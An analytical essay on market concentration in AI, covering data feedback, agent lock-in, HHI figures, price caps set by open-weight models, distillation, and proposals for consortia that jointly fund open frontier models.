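User data would matter much more if a small lead could help a firm gain a larger one. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this process mathematically, with four equally capable firms selling tokens. A firm that improves its AI model attracts more customers, their use gives it more data, and the data improves the model further. But data goes out of date. If a firm serves Q tokens and holds a stock D of useful data, the stock changes at a rate of ηQ − μD, where η is the amount of useful data the firm extracts from each token and μ is the rate at which its stock loses value.

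Zhang and Zhang conclude that the market tips towards a single firm when

(ηQ ÷ μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ

In this condition, θ measures how strongly customers favour a more capable model, and N is the number of firms. The term γ(1 − α) measures how much a model improves with additional data, and δ is the extra rate at which a model loses value as it falls behind the best one. According to the formula, a small lead grows if the feedback on the left-hand side is stronger than δ, and fades if it is weaker.

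They then simulated the market at different values of η/μ, their measure of feedback strength. When the ratio was below about 1.5, a firm that began with 10 percent more data lost its advantage, and the four firms ended with roughly equal shares. When it was above 1.5, that firm took the whole market.

These results come from equations and simulations, without data from the AI market. Zhang and Zhang took some values from other research, but they didn't measure η/μ at any lab. They set it at 1.2 in their main scenario because that was below the threshold. They also assume that each customer chooses a single supplier and that every supplier sells access to its model at the most profitable price, which leaves out freely available weights.

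Customers often buy from more than one lab. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September, with 43.8 percent paying Anthropic and 40.6 percent paying OpenAI. At least half of those that paid for AI must therefore have paid both.

The formula also conflicts with the simulation. When the stock of data is steady, ηQ equals μD, so the first term is 1 whatever the value of η/μ. With Zhang and Zhang's numbers, the left side comes to about 1.6, while δ is 0.6. That would put their main scenario well inside the monopoly range, but it is stable in the simulation. When they removed δ from the simulation, the four firms settled into equal shares, even though in the formula δ keeps the market stable. Strong enough feedback could still tip a market, but a regulator can't use the threshold of 1.5 to judge how close the AI market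 is to tipping.

The strength of the feedback depends on how much labs can learn from their customers. Narayanan and Kapur report that businesses have so far been reluctant to let AI developers train on their data or on records of what their agents do. But they warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the process.

### Why an agent may be harder to leave than a model

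Connecting software to a different model's API takes little work, as the Vercel figures suggested, and routing tools now remove most of what remains. Narayanan and Kapur think that easy switching and the similarity of the leading models will push the price of tokens down towards the cost of running the models. They expect the labs to respond by selling products that customers can't replace so easily, so if they are right, competition between models would make lock-in more likely elsewhere.

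Stored records can tie a customer to a supplier, as in the example of the law firm and its case notes. An agent that works for a company also accumulates custom instructions and knowledge of how the company's teams operate. Suppose a rival agent would save the company $200,000 a year, but moving everything would cost $500,000. The company gains by switching only if the saving lasts more than two and a half years, and few people can predict the AI market that far ahead.

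Narayanan and Kapur see the greatest risk in "digital workers", agents that take part in every team's work. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major AI company. A company that can't take an agent's knowledge elsewhere has in effect hired an employee it can't dismiss. Von Thun makes a similar argument about consumers in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*. An agent that knows someone's preferences and can use their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to leave than a chatbot.

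Bundling gives some companies an advantage before anyone is locked in. Microsoft includes its Copilot agent in Office, Google builds Gemini into Search and Android, and Meta builds its agent, Muse, into WhatsApp and Instagram. A business that already pays for Office may regard Copilot as free and see little reason to buy a separate agent, even a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable office suite or phone system, so bundling could concentrate the market among older technology companies. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) makes a related argument about Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which control much of the distribution. A company that owns both a platform and an agent could also discriminate against competing agents, which is a problem for competition law.

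So far there is little evidence that businesses are locked in. Von Thun himself describes the agent market as competitive. Much of the data an agent needs is in other companies' systems, such as Salesforce and SAP, and open standards could make agents easier to replace. Large customers also have bargaining power. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies told Ramp that customers had the stronger position in contract negotiations. Microsoft and Meta have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems, according to Bloomberg Opinion. But few companies can build a replacement, and small customers have much less power to negotiate.

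### What concentration indices measure

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

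Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for different parts of the AI supply chain, using the figures available in July 2026.

| Shares measured | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by number of frontier models (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Model providers, by use on OpenRouter | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud companies, by revenue | 1,410 | 7 |
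| Countries, by number of frontier models (2026, to July) | about 5,539 | 2 |

By these measures, no company is close to a monopoly over models, but China and the United States produce nearly all of them. The country figure for 2026 rests on only 23 models, but the 2025 sample is larger. Of its 164 frontier models, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, which implies an index of roughly 4,000. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Akimitsu gives 4,174 for the memory used with AI chips, 8,100 for advanced packaging and about 10,000 for the most advanced lithography machines, and argues that public debate focuses on the wrong layers.

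The developer index is the least informative about market power, because it counts each model once regardless of how many people use it. If ten developers each release one model, the index is 1,000, even if one developer earns 91 percent of the revenue and the others earn 1 percent each. An index based on revenue would be 8,290 in that case.

Coding tools show how large the difference can be. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies share 70 percent of what businesses have spent on these tools this year, $34 billion in total, and that one of them has a majority of the market. Those two shares alone put the market's index at 2,900 or more, well above the American threshold.

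Usage figures can mislead in other ways. OpenRouter is a gateway like Vercel's, so its customers aren't typical of the market either. Chinese open-weight models made up about 66 percent of its activity in July, but because their weights are public, that share gives their developers much less control than it would give a closed lab. Akimitsu adds that even a company with a large share may be unable to raise prices if new competitors can enter easily or if its buyers are powerful.

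### Evidence that would favour each side

Both sides can explain falling token prices, so the price drops won't settle the dispute. Goldstein and Salib see healthy competition, while in Korinek and Vipra's comparison with online platforms, a price war is the first stage. What happens when investors stop covering the labs' losses will be better evidence.

The case that AI tends towards concentration would be stronger if training costs rose faster than revenue, labs left the frontier and no newcomers replaced them. It would be stronger still if the remaining labs then raised their prices and kept their customers. Chips would have to be plentiful at the time, because a shortage would also raise prices. If a lab that used its own models for research widened its lead over several generations, that would support Korinek and Vipra's idea that better models help their owner build the next ones. If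 businesses stayed with an agent long after a cheaper and better one had appeared, the most likely explanation would be lock-in.

Goldstein and Salib's view would gain support if new companies kept reaching the frontier, as Elon Musk's xAI did within 17 months of its founding, and if followers kept catching up within months even as training costs rose. If the industry consolidated but several labs still competed on price, that would be strong evidence for their view, because if AI labs are like platforms, the survivors should earn monopoly profits. If businesses regularly moved their agents and everything the agents had stored to new suppliers, that would be good evidence against lock-in.

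## Whether open models limit the power of closed labs

Two closed labs could be the only developers of frontier models and still be unable to charge much, provided their customers could switch to a good open model. A weaker open model would limit prices less, and the limit would last only while someone kept releasing new open models.

### How an open rival caps prices

Suppose a company has a task worth $20 if an AI model completes it and nothing otherwise. An open model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time. An attempt is worth $16 on average, so the company comes out $15 ahead. A closed model succeeds 95 percent of the time, which makes an attempt worth $19. The company also comes out $15 ahead if the closed model costs $4 per attempt, so that is the most it will pay. Without the open model, the closed lab could charge almost $19.

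A closed lab can charge at most the price of the open model plus the value of the closed model's extra successes, which here is 15 percent of $20, or $3. This cap falls as the open model improves.

| Open model succeeds | Closed model succeeds | Most the buyer will pay for the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | $10 |
| 80% | 95% | $4 |
| 90% | 95% | $2 |
| 95% | 95% | $1 |

The same gap in quality matters more when the task is worth more. For a $200 task, the cap rises from $4 to $31. The gap matters less when the buyer can spot a failure at once and try again, as a programmer often can by running tests. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, the open model would cost $1.25 per success on average, and the buyer would pay at most about $1.19 per attempt for the closed model. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the true cap would be higher.

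The open model can hold down the closed model's price even if nobody buys the open one, as in the example, where every buyer chooses the closed model at $3.99. Alderson compares open weights to generic medicines, which push drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and seek profit from new ones. He thinks that if the labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch, especially for less demanding work.

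Prices fit this account best at the cheaper end of the market. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, closed models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI cost between 21 and 31 cents per task in July, compared with 32 cents for the open-weight GLM-5.2. These companies also compete with one another, so open models may not be the only reason for the low prices. At the top, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task, almost three times as much as Kimi K3, which scored only three points lower. Anthropic could evidently charge a lot more for that three-point lead, or for qualities that the tests missed.

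### How many months behind

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months. An open model that only matches a closed model from six months earlier is six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives three such estimates for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports another by Mozilla, using data from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports an estimate for Chinese models only, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

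| What the tests measured | Published in 2026 | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch Capabilities Index) | May | 4 |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September | 4.4 |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October | 6–7 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September | about 7 |
| Five technical fields, including science and software (CAISI) | May | about 8 |

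In December, Amazon's Ergo brought American open models to nearly the same distance behind the closed frontier as Chinese models, which usually trail by four to six months on general indices. Lambert put Ergo's lag at six months, compared with eight or nine for earlier American models, and named GPT-5.5 as the model it had overtaken. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April, which would make the lag just over seven months. Either figure is an improvement, but Ergo's rank among open models depends on the test. It beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own software engineering benchmark and trails it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

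It is harder to say whether open models are catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divided the history of language models into three periods, timed how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each, and found that the time roughly halved from one period to the next. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, while Moonshot needed 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current period of AI agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, so by the time Moonshot caught up, the two labs would typically have released two or three more. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) looked instead at the gap to the latest closed models and thought in February that it was holding steady at about six months.

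In October the gap between the best open model and the leader appeared to quadruple, from 3 points under the old version of the Artificial Analysis index to 12 under version 5, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The best models that people could download scored 32. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the closed record to 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while Ergo scored about 38.

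The gap widened because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in its index, not because open models became worse. Now 60 percent of the score depends on tests or answers that the company keeps private. Developers find it easier to train for a test when they know what it looks like, and Lambert thinks the best open developers do this a little. The new version also gives more weight to long, realistic assignments. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its largest test of office work, in which a model receives thousands of files from a business project lasting several weeks and must produce finished documents. The wider gap therefore comes partly from removing inflated scores and partly from measuring different work. Lambert agrees that the old index overrated open models, but he worries that outsiders can't find mistakes in private tests.

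### Coding, science and long tasks

A buyer in the price example cares about one task, and an average across many tasks can be a very poor guide to performance on it. On FrontierCode 2.0, where models make changes to real open-source software, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but it scored 34 percent on the scientific version of that test, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

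At those success rates, if the open model costs $1, a buyer would pay up to $6.80 to use the closed model on a scientific task worth $20. On the command-line tasks, the buyer would pay nothing extra for the closed model.

Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding because GitHub holds vast amounts of public code and a computer can check whether a program works. Accounting, law and medicine have less public data and less work that a computer can check. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which the leading American labs pay very high prices for new practice environments, and their followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. On this account, open models are furthest behind in the fields closed labs have entered most recently.

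Long tasks seem to widen the gap too. The AI Security Institute compared models on 70 narrow cyber tests and found that GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 4.3 months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole operation. Brand suspects that Kimi's training prepared it better for reaching a stated goal than for working out what to do, which would explain its weaker results on open-ended programming projects.

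Mozilla, by contrast, estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The bigger problem is that small errors in the two fitted growth rates can produce a very large error in the forecast.

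Benchmarks also miss things that users notice. Cloutier and colleagues devised a combined score on which Kimi K3 beat Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it.

### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

Open models look dominant on OpenRouter. Tunguz found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models produced 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be attributed to a named open or closed model. Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens the gateway processed in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Their share had averaged 11 percent in 2025. Not all Chinese models are open, however, since Alibaba keeps some of its models behind an API.

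People use OpenRouter to compare prices and switch quickly, so they are the customers most likely to choose a cheap open model. Its figures don't include a bank with a contract with Anthropic or a student using the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter is also small. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put it at 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens in February, though this is a rough figure from a talk show's summary. A firmer comparison is with Fireworks, a single company that hosts open models. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or at least 280 trillion a week, which is more than all of OpenRouter was processing three months later.

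The Fireworks figure suggests that OpenRouter also misses much open-model use, and nobody outside a company can count the tokens it produces on its own machines. These gaps therefore bias OpenRouter's data both for and against open models. Tunguz nevertheless thinks open models are still only a fraction of all inference.

Open models look much weaker when measured by revenue. Closed suppliers took 96 percent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation study that Tom's Hardware cites. The figure is old, but Vercel's gateway showed a similar contrast this August. Low revenue makes it harder for companies to fund the next open model. It is weak evidence about whether open models restrain prices, because in the example they can do that without any sales.

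A few customers do carry out the threat to switch to open models. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions. CNBC also found that American suppliers' prices per token were still rising, so competition from models 60 to 90 percent cheaper had not forced a general price cut.

### Whether power moves to the owners of chips

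Amodei's claim that open weights mainly shift power to whoever has the most chips explains part of this. Suppose the companies that host an open model have enough chips for 60 million tasks a day, but customers want 100 million at $1 each. The hosts can raise the price, say to $3, until demand falls to 60 million. The weights are still free, but whoever controls the chips now gets the benefit. The closed lab also gains, because the most it can charge in the earlier example rises from $4 to $6.

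The chip shortage that Lambert described seems to be having a similar effect in the real market. He says DeepSeek's DeepInfer release showed how large the margins on serving open models can be. He concludes that open models are still very far from being a commodity, and that until they are, closed labs with larger operations and better-integrated hardware will win. DeepSeek also raised its API prices significantly in August. Its V4.1 Flash was still the most used model on OpenRouter in October, with traffic up 60 percent in a week, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

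The strongest open models have also become harder to run. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Moonshot's previous models, and its output tokens cost almost four times as much. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost 94 cents per task, only slightly less than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving K3 and describes it as an open model that most people who have it can't afford to run. Anyone who wants to avoid renting has to accept a weaker model. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

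Most of the new chips will go to a few cloud companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a forecast that the four largest will invest $665 billion in 2026. They also note that these companies and Nvidia have long-term contracts with TSMC and the memory makers that a newcomer could not quickly match. Amazon can offer Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second on its own Trainium3 chips. A competing host can download Ergo for free but would have to match that speed with whatever chips it can get.

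The evidence is against Amodei's other expectation, that the main beneficiaries would be roughly the same frontier labs. When Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek, Anthropic lost the revenue regardless of who owned the chips that ran DeepSeek. Fireworks has built a very large business on open models without being a frontier lab. According to Alderson, dozens of companies host such models, generally at less than a tenth of the frontier labs' price per token, and a gateway can send each request to whichever host is cheapest. If chips become plentiful, these hosts will have little to compete on except price and service, because they all sell the same model, while Claude will still have only one seller.

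Users also keep a power that the owner of the chips doesn't get. Ergo's licence lets a company retrain the model on its own records and sell products built on the result, subject to Amazon's usage policy. The company can then move its version to another host. Lambert considers this kind of ownership and low prices the two main attractions of open models. Most businesses lack the skill to retrain a model, however, and he says companies building agents keep asking for small, specialised open models that hardly anyone makes.

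Amodei is largely right about the newest and biggest models during a chip shortage, but less so about older abilities, which reach cheaper machines fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year of their release.

### How much open models owe to distillation

If open models kept up mainly by learning from closed ones, closed labs could weaken the limit that open models place on their prices by blocking that learning. In distillation, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, a developer collects perhaps a million prompts and has a stronger model answer them. Ideally the answers include the reasoning that the stronger model normally hides, which developers extract by getting round the API's restrictions. The developer then trains its own model to predict those answers word by word, which is why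 some Chinese models say they are Claude.

Distillation is also only the first step. The developer still has to generate and filter more examples and then put the model through long reinforcement learning. As labs have expanded reinforcement learning, copied answers have probably come to account for a smaller share of a model's ability. Lambert thinks distillation now helps most when a developer enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead.

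The technology writer Ben Thompson disagrees, arguing that developers now also use distillation during reinforcement learning and that distillation is becoming more important. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in this way. Lambert replies that the samples were very small and that grading millions of attempts with a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much.

Lambert also doubts the White House's accusation that Moonshot copied Fable to make Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 only five weeks after Fable 5 came out, which left little time to collect the answers, train on them and complete the later stages. That argument doesn't rule out copying from earlier Claude models. Lambert, who has worked on open models, thought in February that distillation probably explained much of their ability to keep up, though he already expected its role to decline.

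If closed labs blocked access to their models, a Chinese lab could still distil from another lab's open model or from its own previous one. Researchers who publish their complete training methods have found that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from, and that a smaller one can work better. Lambert suggests that open models may even be easier to distil because developers can modify them.

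If the labs stopped distillation completely, open models would probably fall further behind in science and specialised office work, where the closed labs lead and good training problems are scarce. They would lose less ground in coding. In the price example, the closed lab could charge $6 instead of $4 if the open model succeeded 70 percent of the time instead of 80.

The next few months should test Lambert's October prediction that the leading open developers would make substantial gains on the revised index within two or three months, with models such as GLM 6. Insiders blamed Z.ai's delays with GLM-5.5 partly on better defences against distillation, so he may have underestimated that problem. But Chinese developers are also short of chips, and if their gains fall short, it will be hard to tell from outside whether the chip shortage or the defences were responsible.

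### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

Meta, once the leading publisher of open weights, has kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private. Alibaba increasingly releases models first, or only, through its API, and several developers have tightened their licences. Alderson thinks most developers of the best open models could stop publishing them within a year or so. He fears that if training costs keep rising, the market could shrink to a few American labs and a few Chinese ones, or even to one or two Chinese "superlabs" merged by the state.

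Since he wrote, Amazon has gone the other way. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chips division, said that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, "So we decided to plug that hole." Amazon plans to release more models, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Amazon sells computing, so it can gain from Ergo even if the model earns little. Brand doubts that the licence, which asks some commercial users for a share of their revenue, will bring in enough to matter to a company of Amazon's size. But Amazon could change direction again, as it closed its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July, less than five months before it released Ergo.

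Nvidia has a similar reason to publish and has announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027. Its commitment also depends heavily on Jensen Huang. When he resigned in November, Lambert expected much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end. Huang returned within two weeks, but Lambert's alarm shows how few people in the United States can pay for such work and defend it in Washington. Lambert thinks one serious attack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead the government to block Americans from using such models.

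Money alone may not produce a replacement. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and worked on the comparison with Cloutier, argues that talent is the scarce resource, because most of the best researchers work at four American labs. Google, Meta and xAI have all at times fallen behind the best Chinese labs despite outspending them.

Companies that sell chips or computing will probably keep publishing good models as long as the models bring in business. They have less reason to fund one that matches the best closed models, and Chinese developers, who have come closest, face pressure from both governments. A pause in new open releases would not raise prices at once, because hosts could keep serving the old models. But the closed labs would move on to harder work. If they found tasks worth $20 at which their own model succeeded 95 percent of the time and the ageing open model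 only 30 percent, they could charge up to $14.

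## Whether companies can jointly fund an open frontier model

If developers stop releasing strong open models, the companies that buy tokens could fund one together. Whether they would depends largely on how much each can trust the others to pay.

### Ten firms and a $2 billion model

Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model costs $2 billion and is worth $500 million to each of ten firms, because it keeps prices down and protects them if a closed supplier cuts them off. A firm that paid the full cost itself would lose $1.5 billion. If the ten split the cost equally, each pays $200 million and comes out $300 million ahead.

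Full funding is stable because if one firm withdraws, the project is $200 million short, nobody gets the model, and that firm loses its own $300 million gain. Zero funding is also stable, because a firm that contributes $200 million alone gets nothing for it. As in the milder version of the two labs' choice about releasing weights, the firms need confidence in one another.

Each firm needs to be very confident that the others will pay. Suppose payments are not refundable and a firm thinks each of the other nine is 90 percent likely to pay. If the nine decide independently, the chance that all of them pay is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. The firm then has a 39 percent chance of gaining $300 million and a 61 percent chance of losing $200 million, for an average loss of about $6 million. It should stay out, even though it wants the model and thinks each of the others will probably pay.

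A conditional pledge removes the risk of paying first. Each firm promises $200 million, and a bank collects the money only if the promises reach $2 billion by a deadline. Economists call this an assurance contract, and some crowdfunding sites work the same way. A firm that pledges either gains $300 million or pays nothing, so pledging can't leave it worse off. The firms might still fail to agree for other reasons.

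Firms get a refund only if the fundraising misses its target. If they raise the money and the model turns out to be useless, they lose what they paid. A firm asked to pledge $200 million for a model worth $500 million should do so only if it thinks the project has at least a 40 percent chance of success.

### Free riders and the next model

If two more firms that also value the model at $500 million join the group, ten payments are still enough. A firm that pays gains $300 million, while a firm that doesn't pay gains $500 million if ten others do. All twelve would like to be one of the two that don't pay. If three don't pay, there are only nine payments and nobody gets the model. Refunds don't solve this problem. A firm gets its money back if too few others pay, but it still gains more by not paying if ten others will.

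The firms could agree that they will build the model only if all twelve sign and pay about $167 million each, which would make every signature matter again. But if two refused, the other ten would still gain by going ahead, so the two might not believe that the others would cancel the project. In the real market, thousands of companies could download the weights, and no organiser could get them all to sign.

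Giving members early access could also encourage firms to join, as Lambert suggests. But if the model will be built anyway, a firm does better to join only if waiting would cost it more than the $200 million fee, which is two-fifths of the model's $500 million value. A delay that costly would make the model much less open.

Even a consortium that overcame free riding once might not last. Suppose the original ten firms need a new model every six months, and each model costs 50 percent more than the last but is worth another $500 million to each firm. Each firm's share would rise from $200 million to $300 million, then $450 million, then $675 million, so the fourth model would cost each firm more than it is worth. Adding members would lower each share, but in a larger group each firm can more easily hope that others will pay.

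Assuming that each new model adds $500 million of value for a firm is also generous, because the old weights stay free. If the first model is still worth $350 million to a firm when the second is ready, the second adds only $150 million, which is less than even the original $200 million share. The firms would do better to wait until the first model had lost more of its value. A consortium would therefore probably release models less often than the closed labs do.

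### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert proposed his consortium in an April 2026 post on Interconnects, after talking with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads the open model project Marin. He called the consortium the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier. He expected more companies to release small models that customers could adapt, but fewer to give away their strongest ones. Senior people had recently left Alibaba's Qwen team and the non-profit Ai2, and he doubted that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai could keep paying for ever larger training runs.

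More companies would start relying on open models and worry about where the next one would come from. Lambert thought demand could grow much faster if closed labs stopped selling their best models even through APIs. He called a consortium inevitable, though he admitted his instinct was to say it would fail.

The example gives a reason to doubt that a consortium is inevitable. All ten firms want the model and would gain from paying for it together, yet they can still end up without it. Lambert shows convincingly that companies will need a new source of open models, but that need doesn't guarantee they will agree to fund one. Amazon's release of Ergo in December also weakens, at least for now, his claim that only a consortium can work, because Amazon paid for a strong open model by itself.

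### Control, trade secrets and talent

Lambert's main doubt is whether a jointly funded developer could stay focused. Training a model involves thousands of decisions that have to fit together, and a developer that tries to please every member may build something that suits none of them. In the example, five firms might want a small model to run on their own machines, while the other five want a large one for programming. If a compromise is worth $300 million to each firm, each still gains $100 million, but they would lose money by joining if it is worth less than the $200 million each pays.

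Readers who replied on Interconnects thought shared intellectual property would be harder to handle. One compared the consortium to the Linux Foundation, where rival companies jointly maintain the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and compete on the products they build around it. The reader argued that AI labs compete on the model itself, so each would withhold its best methods. Another expected members to rush to add private improvements, leaving the shared model as a bare minimum.

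These objections are strong against a consortium of labs but much weaker against one of banks, hospitals and retailers. Such companies don't sell models, so they could pay one developer in cash without sharing trade secrets about training. Their private improvements would also do little harm. A bank may value an open model at $500 million because it can train a private version on its own records.

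Funding a single developer would also help keep the work focused, but the members would have to find a good one. Dylan Patel, who thinks talent is scarcer than money, says the strong researchers outside the biggest American labs are scattered across a hundred start-ups. By contrast, Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap* that the teams they met in China had 200 or 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who all seemed to want to make one model very good and had no side projects.

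In the same conversation, Lambert speculated that the next generation of models might cost Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot only $4 billion. That difference would decide whether a consortium could work. Ten firms could split a $4 billion bill at $400 million each and still gain. At $10 billion, each would pay $1 billion, twice what the model was worth to it. A new American team would also face the chip shortage.

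### Nvidia's coalition

The closest thing to a consortium so far is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia (2026) announced on 16 March with eight other companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines. Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, said that most organisations can't make the investment alone, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

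However, the announcement doesn't call for members to share the cost. Nvidia and Mistral develop the base model, and training runs on Nvidia's cloud service. Other members contribute expertise and data. Cursor, for example, offers tests based on how programmers use its product. Members also continue to develop their own models. The small print leaves the release and timing of products to Nvidia's "sole discretion". The announcement itself promises members nothing, though companies often use such wording and members may have separate contracts.

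Nvidia can afford to fund an open frontier model. By April it had committed $28 billion to renting cloud servers up to early 2031, about three times the figure a year earlier, according to a report in The Information summarised in 张's *万亿参数！英伟达被曝正在开发新一代AI，目标直指全球顶尖开源模型*. About $7 billion of that falls in a single financial year, more than most leading open labs have ever raised. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* cites a reported $26 billion for Nvidia's open-model effort as a whole.

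The coalition has attracted helpers easily. The start-up Prime Intellect gave it 300,000 simulated environments in which a model can practise tasks. In early December Nvidia announced eight more partners, two in cybersecurity and six in software and data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. But a company that donates test data risks far less than one that pledges $200 million, and the project would continue if it left. The coalition's growth is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would pay for a model.

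In the example, Nvidia would be an eleventh firm, and the model would be worth more than $2 billion to it because free models help it sell chips. It would pay for the model regardless of what the other firms did, so it would need neither pledges nor refunds. But if the model stopped being worth that much to Nvidia, the others would again have to find a way to fund it together.

Lambert listed three ways this could happen. Nemotron might become so good that it competed with the labs that buy most of Nvidia's chips. Those labs might design their own chips, which would cut the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or Nvidia might do so well that it decided to build superintelligence itself and keep the weights private. The first may happen soon, because Nvidia wants its largest Nemotron 4 model to match the best open models.

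Nvidia lists the training data and recipe for Nemotron 3 alongside the weights on its open-source site. If Nvidia stopped developing open models, another developer could build on these instead of starting from nothing, though it would still have to pay for the computing.

### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November tested how much of this depended on him. Two days later, in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) expected Nvidia to cut much of its funding for open models, because Huang had treated these models as an ambitious founder's bet and his successor would first have to steady the company. The Financial Times thought his departure could strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

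Colette Kress, the Nvidia finance chief who stood in for Huang, told analysts on 17 November that the company remained committed to open models. The Chinese technology site IT168 reports that she also spoke of going ahead with the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super shortly after Huang returned.

Nvidia's plans survived, but the test was too short to show much. A new chief executive was unlikely to rewrite a multi-year budget in under two weeks, and a reassuring statement to analysts is easy to make. Nvidia's commercial interest would probably have sustained some of the spending without Huang, but nobody can tell how much, because Lambert may be right that its scale was Huang's personal choice. A contract to pay for the next two models would have committed Nvidia regardless of who ran it.

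Open projects other than Nemotron also depend on Nvidia. In *Jensen Huang's Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia's Open AI Strategy*, Jolyen lists Reflection AI and Thinking Machines among Nvidia's investments, along with a $6 billion deal to license technology from the coding start-up Poolside. If three open projects each had an independent 20 percent chance of losing their funding in a given year, the chance of all three losing it that year would be less than 1 percent. If they all relied on one sponsor, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. Reflection and Thinking Machines have other investors, so the real risk is somewhere in between.

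### Start-ups and Amazon

Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, publishes its Inkling models under permissive licences and runs Tinker, a service for adapting models to particular tasks. Its investors can hope that free models will bring customers to Tinker, although customers can also download the weights and adapt them elsewhere. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects* in November that the company was reportedly about to raise money at a $40 billion valuation. He thought the new funding would not let it keep pace with the closed labs for long.

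Reflection AI also relies on investors. When it joined Nvidia's coalition, its chief executive, Misha Laskin, said that the foundation of intelligence should not be "controlled by a few". Its model Beam, released in October, finished far behind Ergo in Amazon's own tests. Investors in either company will eventually want a return, and if giving models away doesn't produce one, they may press the company to keep its best models closed, as Meta did.

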